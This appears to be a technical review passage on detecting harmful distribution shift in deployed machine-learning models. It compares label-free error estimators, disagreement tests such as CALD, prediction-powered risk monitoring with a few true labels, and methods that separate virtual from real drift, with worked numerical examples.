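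Withholding the pilots is essential. When Darabi and colleagues scored each method on pilots it had already used, a conventional statistical estimator outscored the network in 129 of 130 conditions, including 39 of the 40 in which the network was more accurate. An estimator that stays close to its noisy inputs scores well on such a test, much like a reconstructor that copies its input.

The estimate also depends on the noise variance, σ². If the network's squared error is 0.02 and σ² is 0.10, the average squared difference is 0.12. An operator who underestimates σ² by one decibel, taking it to be 0.079, would calculate an error of 0.041, about twice the true value.

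The monitor raises alarms by feeding its estimates into CUSUM, with a guaranteed minimum for the average number of windows before the first false alarm. The guarantee assumes that successive windows are independent and that extreme errors are rare, and it can fail when a phone stays in one bad spot for many windows. With 100 windows for calibration, the monitor met its target in 113 of 135 settings. Most of the failures came at high signal strength, where extreme errors were more common than the formula assumed. With a more cautious threshold, the monitor met the target in 128 settings, and in all 135 with 200 calibration windows, but took longer to detect changes.

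An error estimate can be accurate but measure the wrong kind of error. When Darabi and colleagues used such an estimate to switch between the network and the conventional estimator, the average channel error fell, but 33–39% of data blocks failed to decode, compared with 16–17% for the conventional estimator alone. The network's errors were smaller but more often in the direction that harms decoding. A second statistic that measures error in that direction reduced the failures to 19–20%.

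### Where to draw the line for harm

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, studied tabular foundation models, which receive a table of labelled examples together with new rows and predict the new labels without any further training. They used 14 datasets, each with a familiar part and a shifted part, and called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than

Δ* = √(ln(1/δ) / N)

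With N = 1,280 test examples from each part and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 4.8 percentage points. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, so if nothing had changed, chance would produce a larger drop at most 5% of the time. Seven of the shifts were harmful by this rule, with drops from 7.4 to 83.5 points.

The rule tests whether a drop is statistically detectable, not whether it matters. With ten times as many examples, the limit would be 1.5 points, and four of the seven "benign" shifts would count as harmful if their measured drops stayed the same. The 4.4-point drop measured on the bank marketing dataset might matter to a bank that loses money on every wrong decision. An operator would do better to choose a tolerance based on the cost of errors, then collect enough labels to measure a drop of that size.

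Nguyen and colleagues also derive where a drop in accuracy comes from. Let r be the ratio of a case's new probability to its old one, and let e be 1 if the model gets the case wrong and 0 otherwise. If the new data contain only cases that could also occur before, then

increase in error rate = E[(r − 1) · e]

with the average taken over the old data. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of cases. If a shift makes all of those cases three times as common, the error rate rises by 2 × 0.10, or 20 points. Any reshuffling among the cases it gets right adds nothing, even if it changes the inputs far more. To distinguish the two without new labels, a monitor needs to locate the model's mistakes.

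### Estimating the error from past mistakes

The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to use the model's average confidence. A calibrated classifier is right in about 90% of the cases where it is 90% confident, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. Solozobov notes that real drift damages calibration, which usually makes the estimate too high. In the pump example, a classifier with 90% average confidence would be estimated as 90% accurate in both worlds.

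A learned error estimator can correct for a model's overconfidence if the model was overconfident in similar ways on labelled data. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou et al., 2024), as summarised by Solozobov, uses such an estimator. In outline, an engineer takes labelled data from before deployment, notes where the main model was wrong, and trains a second model to predict those errors from the inputs. After deployment, the monitor tracks the predicted errors instead of the true ones. If the second model has learned that the main model is often wrong about hot pumps, an increase in hot pumps raises the estimated error, but an increase in some other unfamiliar kind of pump may not.

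The method assumes that the model keeps making mistakes on the same kinds of inputs. This is reasonable for virtual drift among familiar inputs. On inputs outside the training distribution, the error estimator has to extrapolate, just as the main model does. If only the labels change, the estimator's output stays the same.

The false alarm guarantee has similar limits. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) write that label-free methods can control false alarms only by assuming that the model standing in for the labels is calibrated. An operator would need new labels to check this assumption. If the stand-in model begins to overstate the error, harmless changes can trigger alarms more often than the guarantee allows. If it understates the error, the monitor misses harmful changes, which the guarantee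 does not cover even when the assumption holds.

### Tests based on disagreement

Two models that fit the old data equally well can still differ on new inputs, as the virtual sensors with different weights did when gauge B failed. If they give different answers for the same case, at least one is wrong. Disagreement-based tests look for such differences. Nguyen and colleagues describe one, Detectron, which trains a small group of models to agree with the deployed model on familiar data and disagree with it on the new batch. If the new batch resembles the familiar data, the models can't easily do both, so a high rate of disagreement suggests that the old data no longer determine the answers for the new batch.

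Their own method, CALD, adapts the idea to tabular foundation models, which are too expensive to retrain:

1. Set aside 128 labelled examples from normal operation, called the anchor.
2. Record the model's predictions for a new batch of 128 unlabelled examples.
3. Adjust the last part of the network for 50 small steps, so that it stays right on the anchor but contradicts its own predictions on the new batch.
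4. Measure the loss on the anchor, and raise an alarm if it is unusually low.

The alarm is triggered when the loss falls below the 5th percentile of the losses from 50 normal batches. A loss this low means the network could change its predictions on the new batch without making its predictions on the anchor worse, so the new batch probably occupies a different region of the network's feature space from the anchor.

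With the better of two foundation models for each dataset, CALD flagged at least 99% of batches from six of the seven harmful shifts and 71% from the seventh, which used heart disease records. It was less reliable on harmless shifts, flagging at least 98% of batches from the bank marketing data and at least 92% from hospital records where the model's accuracy had improved by 2.3 points. But the alternatives were often worse. Maximum mean discrepancy, for example, flagged nearly every batch from five of the seven harmless shifts.

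These results probably overstate CALD's performance slightly, because the researchers used data known to be shifted to choose its learning rate separately for each dataset, though a single fixed rate gave similar average detection.

All of these tests rely on the assumption that a model is more likely to be wrong where its answers are easy to change. Nguyen and colleagues also ran what amounts to the two-worlds experiment. They left the inputs of ten datasets alone and swapped the labels, which cut accuracy by 52 to 98 points. On nine of the ten, CALD's ROC-AUC stayed within 0.03 of its value without the shift. The exception was a dataset where the sampling procedure had also slightly changed the inputs.

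CALD guarantees that a batch from the same input distribution as the calibration batches triggers an alarm with probability at most α + 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of calibration batches. With α = 5% and K = 50, that is about 7%. The guarantee no longer applies once the input distribution changes, even if the change is harmless, so flagging 92% of the hospital batches does not violate it. It also applies to only one batch at a time, so a monitor that tests a new batch every day will eventually raise a false alarm.

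### Adding a few true labels

Zhang and colleagues assume that the operator can obtain a few labels at every step. They build on a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) that uses only labelled data. It calculates an upper bound U₀ on the model's normal loss and a lower bound Lₜ on its average loss since deployment, and raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U₀ + ε

where ε is the increase the operator will tolerate. With few labels, the bounds are wide and the alarm comes late.

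Prediction-powered risk monitoring narrows them with unlabelled data. A second model, such as a large language model, guesses the missing labels. The estimated loss at each step is

η · (average guessed loss on unlabelled data) + average of (true loss − η · guessed loss) on labelled data

The guessed loss is the loss calculated from the second model's labels, and η sets how much the estimate relies on those labels. Suppose the true error rate is 20%, but the guessed labels imply 12%. With η = 1, the first part averages 12% and the second averages 20% − 12% = 8%, which add up to the true 20%. The guessed loss cancels out on average, however bad the guesses are. In the pump example, if the second model always agreed with the classifier, the first part would be 0% in both worlds, but the second part would be 0% in one and 100% in the other.

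Good guesses reduce the variance of the estimate. Suppose there is one labelled example for every 15 unlabelled ones, the true and guessed error rates are both 20%, and the two losses differ in 10% of cases. The labelled example alone gives a variance of 0.160 per step. Adding the guesses with η = 1 lowers it to 0.111, and the best value, η = 0.64, lowers it to 0.089. If the guesses are unrelated to the truth, the best η is 0 and the method uses only the true labels. Operators must estimate η from earlier steps, because choosing it from the current data would bias the result.

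The experiments used this ratio of one label to 15 unlabelled examples. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the true average loss crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the method using only labels at about step 800, while a method without any labels raised none during the test. For a language model answering questions that became harder, the loss crossed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the method using only labels at about step 530. The guesses therefore brought the alarms forward by 30 or 40 steps, but most of the delay remained.

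Averaging over the whole time since deployment adds further delay. Suppose a model works normally for 300 days, its error rate then jumps by 20 points, and the tolerance is 5 points. The average increase in error does not exceed the tolerance until day 400, so even a monitor with perfect information would take 100 days to raise an alarm. Zhang and colleagues chose this average to detect lasting damage. An operator who needs a faster response could restart the average regularly, but would then have to divide the permitted false alarm probability among the restarts.

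This guarantee is the most useful one described so far. If the average loss never exceeds the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen value (25% in most of the experiments). This holds for any harmless change in the inputs or labels, without any assumption about the second model.

The labelled examples must be a random sample of current cases, and this condition is easy to break. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If engineers open only the pumps classified as worn, they get no labels for worn pumps misclassified as healthy. They would have to open a few pumps chosen at random, including some that seem fine.

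### Separating real drift from virtual drift

An operator may also want to know which kind of drift has occurred. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by building on conformal martingales, the betting scheme described earlier. An ordinary conformal martingale can raise an alarm after any change in the data. *WATCH* weights each old example by the estimated ratio of how common its inputs are now to how common they were before.

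In the earlier example, the tourist season reduces the share of low demand from 90% to 50%. Old examples with low demand then get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and those with high demand get 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted average of the old squared errors is 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.9 = 0.50. This is the loss the company should expect in the tourist season, so a loss of 0.50 is no evidence of real drift.

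The false alarm guarantee extends from unchanged data to virtual drift only if the estimated weights are correct. Weighting is impossible when new inputs have no counterpart among the old ones, and *WATCH* reports such cases as extreme changes in the inputs. Detecting a change in the labels alone still requires scores calculated from true labels.

Oda compared a re-implementation of *WATCH* with the two-classifier method described earlier. *WATCH* detected drift much faster on STAGGER, where the drift is strong, needing 34 to 51 examples. But with its threshold set to avoid false alarms, it missed three of five drifts on SEA. On two of five streams without drift, it raised false alarms at every threshold tried. Five streams are very few, and the original software might do better.

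Oda's own method splits the information that an example carries about its period, Z, into two parts:

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

The first part measures how much the inputs alone reveal about the period, so it is above zero when P(X) changes. The second measures how much more the labels reveal, and it is zero if P(Y|X) has stayed the same. With two equally likely periods, the total cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. If the first part is 0.65, the second is at most 0.04, even if the labels now follow a completely different rule. A small second part is then no evidence that the rule is unchanged, so Oda marks the periods as incomparable when the first part exceeds 90% of ln 2.

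The type of drift is not enough to tell whether it is harmful, since the tourist season's drift is purely virtual and still raises the loss. On a stream of insect recordings, Oda found that every documented change mixed virtual and real drift.

The method had no false alarms in 40 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. With an ordinary test applied after every block of data, it reached a verdict on borderline drifts in 63% of runs, split almost evenly between the two types. A version based on betting avoids this problem and limits the total probability of a false alarm across repeated tests, but detection took about 20% longer. The limit covers only the period up to the next alarm, when the monitor starts again with new reference data, so an operator who wants a lifetime limit has to reserve part of the permitted probability for every restart.

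The split needs labels only to detect real drift. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 examples, real drift was detected 2,300 examples after the change instead of 1,300, and a delay of 2,000 raised this to 3,300. Virtual drift was detected as quickly as before. If the same pattern held for a lender whose labels take a year to arrive, the lender would make decisions for an extra year before the monitor could detect that the rule had changed.
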